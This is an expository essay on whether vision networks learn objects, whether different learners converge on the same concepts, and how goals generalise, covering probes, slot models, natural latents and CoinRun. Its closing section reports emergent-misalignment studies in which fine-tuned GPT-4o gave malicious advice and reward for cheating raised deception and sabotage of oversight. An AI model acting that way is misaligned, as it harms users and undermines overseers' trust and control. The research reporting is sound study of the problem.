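The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection with a mask for every object. Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so always answering "different" gives 72.6% accuracy. The last column of the table, calculated from the published accuracies, shows the share of this baseline's errors that the probe eliminated.

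| Network | Training task | Accuracy | Errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Agreement between views of an image, and prediction of features of hidden patches | 90.2% | 64% |
| Supervised | Naming the main object | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE | Reconstructing the pixels of hidden patches | 76.3% | 14% |

All four were large vision Transformers, and none had slots. MAE's low score suggests that the architecture alone does not produce the grouping. In DINOv2, the probe did better than one that compared the patches' predicted classes, so the features distinguish individual objects as well as kinds of object.

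This distinction is strongest in the middle of the network. Li and colleagues made a picture with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2, the probe separated the individual cars, but in later layers it increasingly grouped all the red cars together. They suggest that the network needs information about position to tell similar objects apart and discards it in later layers.

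Li and colleagues also tested whether DINOv2 uses this grouping information. When they shuffled the part of the features that the probe relies on between patches, the overlap of predicted and true masks for individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the network did worse at its own training task. This is consistent with grouping being useful to the network, but the shuffled part may also contain other information. They say they have not established a causal link between grouping and performance on other tasks.

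### The limits of emergent grouping

An average accuracy of 90% hides some large failures. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, trained similar probes and measured how the result depends on the distance d between two patches of the same object. The probability that the probe assigns them to one object roughly follows

P = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

For an early layer of DINOv3 on COCO photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c was about 0.43. At a distance of 15 patches, the first term has fallen to about 7% of its starting value, leaving little more than the constant. On ADE20K, accuracy on pairs from the same object was 97.5% for the smallest objects and 61.6% for the largest, mainly because large objects contain more pairs of patches that are far apart.

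The probe was also 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class, such as two chairs, than two objects of different classes. It grouped parts with their wholes as readily as it grouped two patches of the whole. The features thus contain useful but incomplete information about which patches belong together. The exact distances Singal reports depend on the layer and the type of probe, but the decline with distance appeared with all three types he tried.

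A model of video must also keep track of which object is which over time. *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) argues that the repeated rounds of grouping in slot-based networks rediscover structure that the pretrained encoder has already found. On YouTube videos, finding the objects separately in each frame gave an ARI of 41.7%, about the same as the 41.9% of the slot-based network SlotContrast. When the score also required each object to keep the same label from frame to frame, SlotContrast reached 32.1% and the frame-by-frame method 12.1%.

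### Which training tasks produce grouping

Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, compared nine networks with people. They showed 72 students photographs with two dots and asked whether both dots were on the same object. The students were right 90% of the time. A small classifier answered the same questions from each network's final features at the two dots.

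It was right 91.9% of the time with DINOv3, 89.0% with DINOv2, 80.7% with MAE and 76.5% with the original DINO. Transformers of the same size trained on class labels scored 70.6% to 72.2%. A convolutional network trained on labels scored 67.4%, but one trained to imitate a DINOv3 Transformer scored 86.7%. The training task therefore mattered more than the architecture in this comparison, although the amount of training data also varied.

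MAE did better than the supervised Transformers in Adeli and colleagues' test, but much worse than the supervised network in Li and colleagues' test. One possible reason is that Adeli and colleagues used only the final layer, while Li and colleagues used the best layer of each network, which for the supervised one was less than halfway through.

Adeli and colleagues also trained the supervised networks to reproduce DINOv3's pattern of similarities between patches while continuing to classify images. The networks' accuracy on the dot task rose by about 8 to 18 points. A designer can thus add a preference for grouping through the training objective, without adding slots or otherwise changing the architecture.

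The training objective can also hide the grouping. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, looked for the main object in an image by dividing its patches into two groups by similarity, without a trained probe. DINOv2 and DINOv3 did far worse than the older DINO. Lin and colleagues traced the problem to smooth patterns that the newer networks' features form even when the input is random noise. In a medium-sized DINOv3, the 2% of feature-space directions that carry these patterns account for 65% of the variation between patches in photographs. Shrinking the features along these directions raised the share of photographs in which the method located an object from 42.5% to 68.1%. The information about objects was already present, and a trained probe can learn to ignore the patterns that obscure it.

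To find the cause, Lin and colleagues trained two small Transformers on the same images, in the same order, from the same random seed. The first only had to produce matching descriptions of different crops of an image, as in DINO. The second also had to predict the features of hidden patches, as in DINOv2 and DINOv3. The patterns stayed strong in the second network's final layer, and it was worse than the first at locating objects. This is unusually direct evidence that the training objective matters, because most other comparisons of objectives also involve different data or architectures.

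Objects emerge partly because of the training tasks researchers chose, not from scale alone. A task that rewards agreement between crops of an image favours whatever the crops have in common, which is often an object. The evidence supports Sutton's view in that nobody had to specify objects in the architecture, but the training task still counts as a bias under Goyal and Bengio's broader definition.

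### Slots in place of pretraining

Đukić, Lebailly and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Object-Centric Pretraining via Target Encoder Bootstrapping*, tested whether slots could make up for having less data. DINOSAUR's slots learn to reproduce target features from a fixed, pretrained network. In OCEBO, the system introduced in the paper, the network that supplies the targets starts with random weights, which then slowly follow those of the slot-based network's own encoder. The slots therefore influence the targets, which improve as the slots learn.

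At the start of training, the targets contain almost no useful information, and slots trained on them divide every image into blocks or stripes. OCEBO therefore compares two overlapping crops of an image and trains only on patches that the target network can match between them. About 10% of patches met this condition in the first epoch and about 70% after 200 epochs. Without this filter, the slots reverted to dividing images by position.

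The table compares OCEBO, trained on 241,000 COCO images, with slot-based networks whose encoders were pretrained on other images. The first row gives the number of pretraining images. The other rows give the ARI for objects, then mBO, both in percent. None of the networks had trained on the test datasets.

| | OCEBO | SlotDiffusion | DINOSAUR | FT-DINOSAUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images behind the pretrained encoder | None | 1.3 million | 142 million | 142 million |
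| MOVi-C | 63.1 / 27.3 | 66.9 / 43.6 | 67.0 / 34.5 | 71.3 / 44.2 |
| MOVi-E | 66.8 / 22.1 | 67.6 / 26.4 | 71.1 / 24.2 | 71.1 / 29.9 |
| VOC | 22.4 / 34.4 | 21.1 / 42.0 | 24.0 / 37.2 | 24.0 / 37.6 |
| EntitySeg | 44.2 / 16.0 | 43.7 / 25.1 | 43.5 / 19.4 | 48.1 / 28.4 |

Đukić and colleagues call the performance comparable. This is fair for ARI, where OCEBO scored within 5 points of DINOSAUR on all four collections and slightly higher on one. Its mBO was lower than every other network's on all four, by up to 17 points. The researchers note that the models are not directly comparable, partly because OCEBO lacks refinements that improve the others' masks. The scores measure only how well the masks match the objects, not whether OCEBO's slots are as useful for recognising objects or handling new combinations.

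Most of the 142 million images DINOv2 was trained on may also be unnecessary for this task. That is almost 600 times as many images as OCEBO was trained on. SlotDiffusion's encoder was trained on only about five times as many as OCEBO, yet SlotDiffusion scored nearly as well as DINOSAUR on ARI and better on mBO.

Another experiment gives better evidence that slots help a network find objects when training data is limited. Đukić and colleagues trained a network on only 118,000 COCO images with DINO's whole-image objective alone, and added slots afterwards. The resulting model put all pixels into one slot and scored an ARI of 8.0% on MOVi-E. OCEBO, which was trained on the same images with slots from the start, scored 54.8%.

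OCEBO's performance also depends on the kind of images used for training. Going from 118,000 to 241,000 COCO images raised its ARI on MOVi-E from 54.8% to 66.8%, although mBO fell from 25.8% to 22.1%. But training on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images, gave an ARI of only 46.0%. Most ImageNet photographs show a single large object, so they provide little training signal for separating objects into different slots.

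### The price of structure and the price of data

Goyal and Bengio describe built-in structure as "training data in disguise", an idea they credit to the machine-learning researcher Max Welling. For example, suppose a scene has four objects, each of which can be in ten states. A network that learns about each object separately has 40 states to learn, while one that treats the scene as a whole may need examples from all 10,000 combinations. Adding a fifth object raises these totals to 50 and 100,000. Building in a separation between objects can therefore reduce the data needed, but only if the objects can be understood separately.

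Built-in structure requires little data, but more data does not correct its errors. A network with seven slots cannot give every person in a crowd a separate slot, however many photographs of crowds it is trained on. Goyal and Bengio accept that imperfect biases do most harm with large datasets, and that even good biases may help less when data is plentiful. Slots also take effort to train, as the collapses in OCEBO show, and they may discard details that a later task needs.

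Large-scale training requires many images and a lot of computation, and segmentation models also need annotators. The images must also vary in the right ways. If every penguin in the training photographs stands on ice, a million more such photographs will not teach a network to ignore the ice. Someone has to notice the gap and find or create pictures of penguins elsewhere. A built-in structure that separates animals from backgrounds could help even if nobody knew in advance which combination was missing.

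Built-in structure should therefore stop helping when the training data already covers the variety in later cases and the network is large enough to use it. The question-answering experiments on artificial scenes followed this pattern. Goyal and Bengio expect structure to matter most when only a few examples of a new situation are available, and suggest making comparisons under that condition.

Few experiments directly measure how much large-scale pretraining slots could replace. Most recent slot-based networks start from DINO's features, so comparing them with dense features shows only what slots add to that pretraining. Researchers would have to train networks with and without slots on the same images, at several dataset sizes, and test both on new combinations. Đukić and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the same images, but at only one dataset size, and tested only how well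 they found objects.

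## Whether different learners arrive at the same objects and concepts

If every good predictor has to find the same structure in the world, a built-in bias for objects mainly affects how quickly a network learns and how much data it needs. The network would reach much the same concepts without the bias. But if several structures predict the training data equally well, the bias determines how the network extends each concept to new cases. For example, photographs of cats nearly always show a cat's outline and a cat's fur together, so a network could extend the category to anything with the outline or to anything with the fur and still fit the photographs.

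### Summaries that matter at a distance

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, argues for a version of the first view, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstraction*, an index of posts on LessWrong, the online forum where he developed the idea, divides the hypothesis into two parts. The first is that, for most physical systems, a summary of the information relevant far away is much more compact than a full description of the system, and these summaries are the objects and concepts that people normally use. The second is that a wide variety of learners will come to use approximately the same summaries.

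"Far away" can refer to time as well as space. A full description of the gas in a sealed, insulated box lists the position and velocity of every molecule, but each collision magnifies any error in the list, so it soon stops being useful for prediction. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same, and they are enough to predict the pressure on the walls. After a while, nothing else about the gas helps much, whatever kind of mind or program makes the prediction.

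Solid objects can be summarised in a similar way. A mug contains an enormous number of atoms, but its shape and pose are enough to predict where its handle will be and whether it will hide a spoon. Capsule decoders have this regularity built in, and if the hypothesis is right, other networks should learn it from data.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite everyday evidence that concepts converge. Children learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could mean. Researchers can also merge separately trained networks with some success. Neither fact guarantees this convergence, because two models can make identical predictions with entirely different latents, as the two codes for the disc did. Wentworth and Lorell therefore looked for conditions that guarantee one model's latents can be recovered from another's.

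### Natural latents

Suppose Alice and Bob have models that assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model has a latent that accounts for the connection between the observations. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, X₁ provides no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

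In the box of gas, let X₁ and X₂ be the states of the molecules in two well-separated regions. Measurements in either region give almost exactly the same temperature, so the temperature is redundant. Given the temperature, the details of one region don't help predict those of the other, so the temperature also mediates between them.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. Bob's latent must contain all the information shared by X₁ and X₂, which includes Alice's latent because it can be determined from either observation.

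They also prove the converse. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ provides no further information about X₂ once he has X₁. He could equally use X₂. For Alice's guarantee to cover every choice Bob might make, X₁ and X₂ must each determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorems still work when the conditions hold only approximately. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and Carol flips it in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates between the two batches. Unless the coin is close to fair, the more common result in the first batch is nearly always the more common one in the second. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a single fair flip. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that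 majority.

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. For example, the heights of a father and son are related through the genes they share. These genes mediate between the heights, but they are not redundant, because neither height alone determines them.

### What the theorems leave open

Critics objected in 2023 that the earlier theorems concern only what information a latent contains, not its form, and the objection also applies to the 2025 version. An encrypted file contains the same information as the original but is useless to someone who cannot decrypt it. Similarly, if Bob's latent is a complete list of the molecules in one region, it determines the temperature without containing it as a separate number. Wentworth accepts this limitation. For the same reason, the theorems do not solve the problem of the rotated disc. Each of its two codes determines the other, so they count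 as equivalent under the theorems, even though only one keeps position and brightness separate.

A second objection is that natural latents depend on how someone divides the world into observations. Suppose two particles lie on a line, both near +5 or both near −5, with equal probability. Each particle deviates from that point by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Either particle's position is enough to tell which side both are on, with less than one mistake in a million, and the positions are independent given the side, so the side is very nearly a natural latent.

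A physicist might instead describe the same particles by their average position and the displacement from one to the other. These two quantities are independent, because the sum and difference of two such errors are independent. The displacement gives no information about the side, so the side is no longer redundant and there is no longer a natural latent.

Wentworth answers that physics supplies a preferred way to divide the world into parts, because things mainly affect what is near them, so a description that mixes the states of distant places is a poor starting point. This is reasonable for gases and mugs, but it's less clear what the preferred division would be for something like a person's decisions. The 2025 theorems explicitly assume that both learners agree on a division.

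The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the two observations, so they do not cover a change in circumstances that makes those predictions differ. They do not show that training will lead real networks to natural latents, or that most useful concepts are natural latents.

### Measuring agreement between networks

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different architectures, objectives and types of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. The shadows correspond to data such as photographs and sentences, which are produced by real events.

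Two networks may use codes of different lengths, so comparing the codes number by number makes no sense. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs each network treats as similar. They represent the similarity of inputs i and j by the scalar product of their codes:

K(i, j) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

Agreement between two networks is measured by listing, for each input, the k other inputs that are most similar to it in each network, then averaging the share of the two lists that overlaps. If four of the ten nearest neighbours of a mug photograph are the same in both networks, the photograph's score is 0.4. The comparison between a vision network and a language model uses pictures from Wikipedia for the first and their captions for the second, and checks whether the pictures and captions have matching neighbours.

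Among 78 vision networks, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks were more similar to one another than weaker ones were. Better language models also matched vision networks more closely. CLIP, which was trained on captions as well as images, matched the language models most closely, but further training to classify ImageNet photographs reduced the match.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. First, fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so adding tasks narrows the range of suitable representations. Second, larger networks can represent more functions, so they are more likely to include the best one. Third, networks tend to settle on simple solutions, which narrows the range again. The first two reasons depend on the tasks having a common best solution, and the third on the networks sharing a bias towards simplicity. They acknowledge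 that different sensors may limit convergence. For example, touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour.

Two networks can have the same similarities between images, and so get a perfect score on this measure, even if only one of them has separate latents for separate objects. Rotating a code does not change its scalar products, so the original and rotated codes for the disc would score 1.

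### Agreement by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some common measures of similarity between networks give larger networks higher scores even when there is no real agreement. One cause, which they call the width confounder, is that chance correlations raise the score when networks use more numbers to represent each input. On centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all pairs of inputs at once, two unrelated networks that each represent n inputs with d random numbers per input score roughly d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.09 for 100 numbers per input and 0.5 for 1,000.

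The other cause is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances to score high by luck.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one network, so that a photograph of a mug might be paired with a caption about a horse. They recalculate the score after each of many shuffles and count the real score only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. When researchers report the score for the best pair of layers, the procedure also takes the best pair's score after each shuffle.

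After this correction, the convergence shown by measures of overall structure largely disappeared. Agreement on nearest neighbours survived, including between vision and language, but agreement on the exact distances to those neighbours did not. Two networks may both place mugs near cups but differ on whether mugs are closer to chairs or to dogs. Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, limited to convergence on which things are neighbours. Chance affects the neighbour measure much less, contributing only about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs.

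### Shared architectures and shared data

Real agreement between networks could still come from a shared architecture rather than from the world. Most large networks are Transformers, and *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, suggests that this matters. It reports an average CKA, a measure of how similar two models' representations are, of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for the same kinds of model with random weights, which means that training had made the models less alike.

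This is good evidence that a high CKA score need not reflect learning, but it does not show that the trained models agree only because of their architecture. Untrained models might agree because they all give similar codes to texts that share words, while trained models might agree because they give similar codes to texts with similar meanings. Some of the 0.864 may also be the chance similarity that Gröger and colleagues describe.

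Training data is another possible explanation. The photographs and text mostly cover things at a human scale that people found worth recording. Networks trained on such data could converge on how people see and describe the world, even if a learner with very different sensors would divide it up differently. Collecting more photographs and text doesn't remove this bias.

Models can also be compared with brains, which have a different architecture. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the Platonic hypothesis predicts that models will match brain activity more closely if they are larger, trained on more tasks or trained on several types of data. Even a clear match would not remove the problem of shared data, because language models learn from text that human brains produced.

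There is also no consensus on what the networks are supposed to converge on, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026). The paper points out that measured agreement depends on the inputs used to measure it as well as on the models. Two networks might agree closely on ordinary photographs and much less on unusual ones.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical version of this concern, called the disjunction problem. Suppose every penguin in the training photographs stands on ice. One network might learn to respond to penguins, and another to either penguins or ice. Both would respond identically to photographs of penguins, so their similarity would not show which concept either had learned, but a photograph of bare ice would. The paper argues that measures based on correlations cannot determine which concept a network has learned, and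 suggests examining how representations are used in tasks.

Most tests of convergence have used static inputs such as images and captions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in predicting the effects of actions as largely unexplored. Agreement on these predictions would tell us more about planning, since two networks can group the same scenes together and still predict different results when a robot pushes an object.

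### A cat with the skin of an elephant

The best-known test of whether networks extend categories as people do comes from *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (2019). Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People and networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people followed the shape about 96% of the time, while a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet did so 22% of the time.

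Both people and networks could recognise ordinary photographs of cats, so testing them only on such photographs would not have shown that the networks relied more on texture than people did. Texture was enough to label most of the training images, so training did little to make the networks learn outlines. A network can fail to learn a useful concept that is available in the data, because training stops rewarding improvements once an easier solution works.

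Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same architecture on images whose textures had been replaced with those of random paintings. Texture no longer indicated the category, and the network classified images by shape about 81% of the time. Changing the training data, but not the architecture, had changed how the network extended its categories.

Later networks came closer to people. Dehghani and colleagues reported 87% shape answers in 2023 for a vision Transformer with 22 billion weights, and Jaini and colleagues reached 99% the same year by using Imagen, an image generator, as a classifier. In 2024, Gavrikov and colleagues found that vision-language models still followed shape less often than people did, but that changing only the wording of the question could move the share of shape answers from 49% to 72%. These models had evidently learned about both shape and texture, and the question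 influenced which one they used.

The improvement fits the idea that larger and more varied training leads to more human-like concepts. However, agreement with people on this test does not show that shape is the only correct basis for a category, since texture would be the right basis for sorting fabrics.

### Indispensable and optional concepts

Some critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis argue that it may hold for basic concepts but fail for more specific ones. "Discrete object" is probably a basic concept that every capable learner needs. When a mug moves, all its parts move with it. A learner that missed this would have to predict each part separately, so it would need far more data or make worse predictions. This disadvantage would show up in training, which would push any sufficiently flexible learner toward the concept.

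Experiments with capsules and slots show that whether different learners arrive at the same objects and concepts depends on the training task. Training on reconstruction alone did not reliably produce objects. Capsule templates switched between strokes, and GENESIS with a strong decoder put whole scenes into one component. Reconstruction rewards a network for keeping every detail of an image, whereas the natural abstraction hypothesis concerns the small amount of information that matters elsewhere.

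DINO's training is closer to Wentworth's redundancy condition, because it rewards codes that the network can compute from either of two crops. This may help explain why its successors group patches into objects fairly well, although a network trained to reconstruct pixels did better than the original DINO in one comparison with people. If this explanation is right, many learners will find objects when they have to relate one part of a scene to another, but may miss them when they only have to compress the scene.

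Even if every capable learner needs some concept of an object, learners may draw the boundaries between objects differently. A rider and a bicycle move together on the road, so treating them as one object is better for predicting traffic. But they separate when the rider stops and gets off, and predicting that is easier if they are treated as two. A learner could use both descriptions, so the world does not determine a single correct number of object slots.

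"Human values" may be optional in a stronger sense, because several models of them can predict the same behaviour. Suppose a man says he wants to stop smoking but lights a cigarette every evening. He could be modelled as wanting to smoke and saying otherwise to please his family, as wanting to stop but lacking self-control, or as having two competing desires, neither of which is his real one. With suitable details, all three models predict what he will say and do on an ordinary evening.

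The models differ when someone offers him a pill that would permanently remove the craving. The first predicts that he will refuse it, the second that he will accept, and the third that his answer will depend on which desire is stronger at the time. A learner's bias towards one of these models would therefore not affect its predictions until the offer came.

Learners may agree more than this example suggests, because people write a great deal about what they value, and a model that predicts text has to learn how they use words such as "fair" and "harmful". But people disagree about these words, and their values reflect particular evolutionary and cultural histories that a short summary may not capture. A language model could learn several conceptions of fairness and use different ones in different contexts, much as the vision-language models used shape or texture depending on the question.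 Data about smokers who have taken or refused such a pill would help distinguish the three models, but there is no such data for choices nobody has faced yet.

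## What object biases imply for how goals and behaviour generalise

A system can have the same concept of a coin as people do and still not go after coins. Three claims about such a system are easy to confuse:

- Representing: the system has a separate internal description of the coin.
- Using: its behaviour depends on that description, so it acts differently if the description changes.
- Pursuing: it tries to get the coin in situations unlike those in training.

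Built-in biases for objects mainly affect what a learner represents. Even if every capable learner forms the concept of a coin, as the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests, this does not mean that it will use the concept or pursue coins.

Each claim can fail separately and needs its own test. A probe can show that a network's features contain the coin's position, but later layers may not use it. To test for use, researchers have to change the coin, or the network's representation of it, and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Even if it does, the network may not be pursuing the coin, because it could be using the coin only as a landmark for the exit. To test for pursuit, researchers need situations where reaching the coin and reaching the exit require different actions.

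### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from numerical rewards. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. Every level had a different layout, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

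The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The reward had always been for the coin, so the error was not in the reward.

Counting collected coins can hide the problem, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels where the coin was placed at random, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and its small advantage may have come from being better at staying alive.

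A perfect slot for the coin would not have settled which goal the agent learned. Suppose an agent receives the exact positions of the coin, c, and the end wall, w, and moves towards the point

t = a·c + b·w

where training sets the weights a and b. In the training levels c and w are practically equal, so any two weights that add up to 1 send the agent to the right place. If both start at zero, gradient descent changes them equally and stops at a = b = ½. Now put the coin at position 8 and the wall at position 20. With a = 1 and b = 0 the agent goes to the coin, and with a = 0 and b = 1 it goes to the wall. With equal weights it goes to position 14, where there is nothing.

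The slot supplies c, but it doesn't determine a. The slot might make the coin easier to use than pixels do, but a slot for the wall would do the same for the wall. An agent can also learn to keep moving right, which requires neither position.

Langosco and colleagues found evidence that their agent had learned something like this. The agent consisted of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic still gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor and critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

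### Which property, and for what purpose

Recognising the right object also doesn't determine which of its properties an agent will pursue. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalised by colour rather than shape. Slots that represented colour and shape separately would have described both objects correctly, but they would not have determined which one the agent chose.

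A third game shows the difference between using an object and pursuing it as a goal. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Its behaviour clearly depended on the keys, but it treated them as worth having for their own sake, not just for opening chests.

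In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. More varied training helped less in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, but the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. Training had already penalised going straight to the corner, but not enough to remove the habit.

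### The wrong paddle in Pong

Representing objects separately can help people find and remove a wrong cue that an agent relies on. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents for Atari video games that make every decision through concepts people can read. One component lists the objects on the screen and their properties, and fixed functions calculate relations between them, such as distances. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about these numbers, then chooses the action. The tree imitates a small neural network that has learned the game by reinforcement learning.

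In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The tree showed that the agent positioned its paddle by the height of its opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, and the heights of that paddle and the ball have a correlation above 0.99.

Delfosse and colleagues checked this by making the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The object-based agent and ordinary agents trained on pixels all fell to the level of random play. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the pixel agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made their play look sensible. Such maps show which parts of the screen a network is sensitive to, but not how it uses them.

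The researchers then deleted the opponent from the list of objects, and the agent learned to play well whether or not the opponent was visible. The first object-based agent had also learned the shortcut, so representing objects separately had not prevented it. But separate objects did make the shortcut easy to see and remove, with the help of a readable decision tree and a person who could recognise the cue as wrong.

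Kangaroo, another of the games, had a different problem. The agent was meant to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but it stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys, which the game rewarded with more points. The researchers solved this by adding a reward based on the agent's distance to the baby, which is easy to define when objects have coordinates.

These agents do not show that slots learned without labels would be equally useful, because Delfosse and colleagues took the objects from the game's memory, which gave nearly perfect information. They also simulated a less reliable source by removing 5% of objects and adding errors of a few pixels to the positions. With this noise, agents that kept the neural network instead of the tree learned about as well as without it in every game except Kangaroo. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024)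 presents a version of the design whose components learned without labels.

### Easier games and relative positions

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested whether object-based agents cope with changes that should not make a game harder. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. They made such changes to 15 games and compared agents with people who had practised the originals. People's scores rose in 13 games, sharply in 11 of those.

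Changes of colour did not affect object-based agents, as expected, but most changes to the gameplay made them perform much worse. The decision-tree agents held up best, losing less than 30% of their performance in nine games. An agent with accurate information about objects can still fail if it has learned the wrong rule for using that information. Similarly, the question-answering model had every object's true properties but still failed on many new combinations.

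How a system describes each object's position also matters. Most object-based agents receive coordinates measured from a corner of the screen, so a pot five pixels to the right of the player has different coordinates in every part of the screen. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, instead subtract the position of a chosen object, called the anchor. If everything moves by the same amount s, the result stays the same:

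(p + s) − (q + s) = p − q

Capsule decoders use a similar idea when they store a part's pose relative to its object.

The table shows results on Atari games. A score of 1 is human level. The last two columns show how much performance fell, without further training, when the researchers altered the games or shifted the whole picture.

| Network | Input | Score | Loss, altered games | Loss, shifted picture |
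|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Pixels | 0.69 | 7% | 88% |
| Simple | Absolute positions | 0.62 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple | Relative positions | 0.77 | 7% | 5% |
| Transformer | Absolute positions | 0.54 | 30% | 50% |
| Transformer | Relative positions | 1.10 | 4% | about 1% |

Both object-based agents did worse than the pixel agent on the original games when given absolute positions, even though they received clean information about the objects, but better when given relative positions. The results for shifted pictures follow from the design, since shifting does not change relative positions, and the small losses are random variation. The losses on altered games are harder to interpret. The pixel agent lost only 7%, while most pixel agents did far worse in Blüml and colleagues' tests, so the results probably depend heavily on which games and changes are chosen.

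Relative positions help only if the anchor is relevant to the task. Derstroff and colleagues tested this in a game where the agent chases one moving target among distractors. The agent made 22.4 catches per 500 steps with itself as the anchor and 20.7 with the target as the anchor. It made 0.7 with a distractor and 1.4 with a fixed landmark, both no better than the 1.8 it made with absolute positions. The researchers chose each anchor by hand, so they built their own judgement about what matters in the game into the successful versions.

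### Bad advice about cars

Language models can also learn more than one rule from the same examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, all of insecure code. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues extended the experiment to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions per area, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one kind of answer at a time, then asked it 44 questions meant to reveal malicious intent or a willingness to promote illegal or unethical acts.

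Training on wrong answers in any of the areas made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training changed similarly, so the effect does not depend on undoing safety training.

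Reinforcement learning produced the same effect in o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, when an automatic grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on a representation of misaligned behaviour that the model already had. The retrained model sometimes described itself in its reasoning as a "bad boy" or a similar character.

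Rewarding a model for cheating on real coding tasks did not make it broadly misaligned, although it increased deception and sabotage of oversight. When the training data was mixed, the outcome depended on the proportion of wrong answers. The 44 questions also measure what a model says, which is weaker evidence of goals than the CoinRun agent's actions.

### Why the broad change wins

A model trained on bad car advice could fit the examples either by learning to give bad advice about cars or by becoming harmful in general. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that the general solution is more efficient and more stable than the narrow one, which makes it easier for training to reach.

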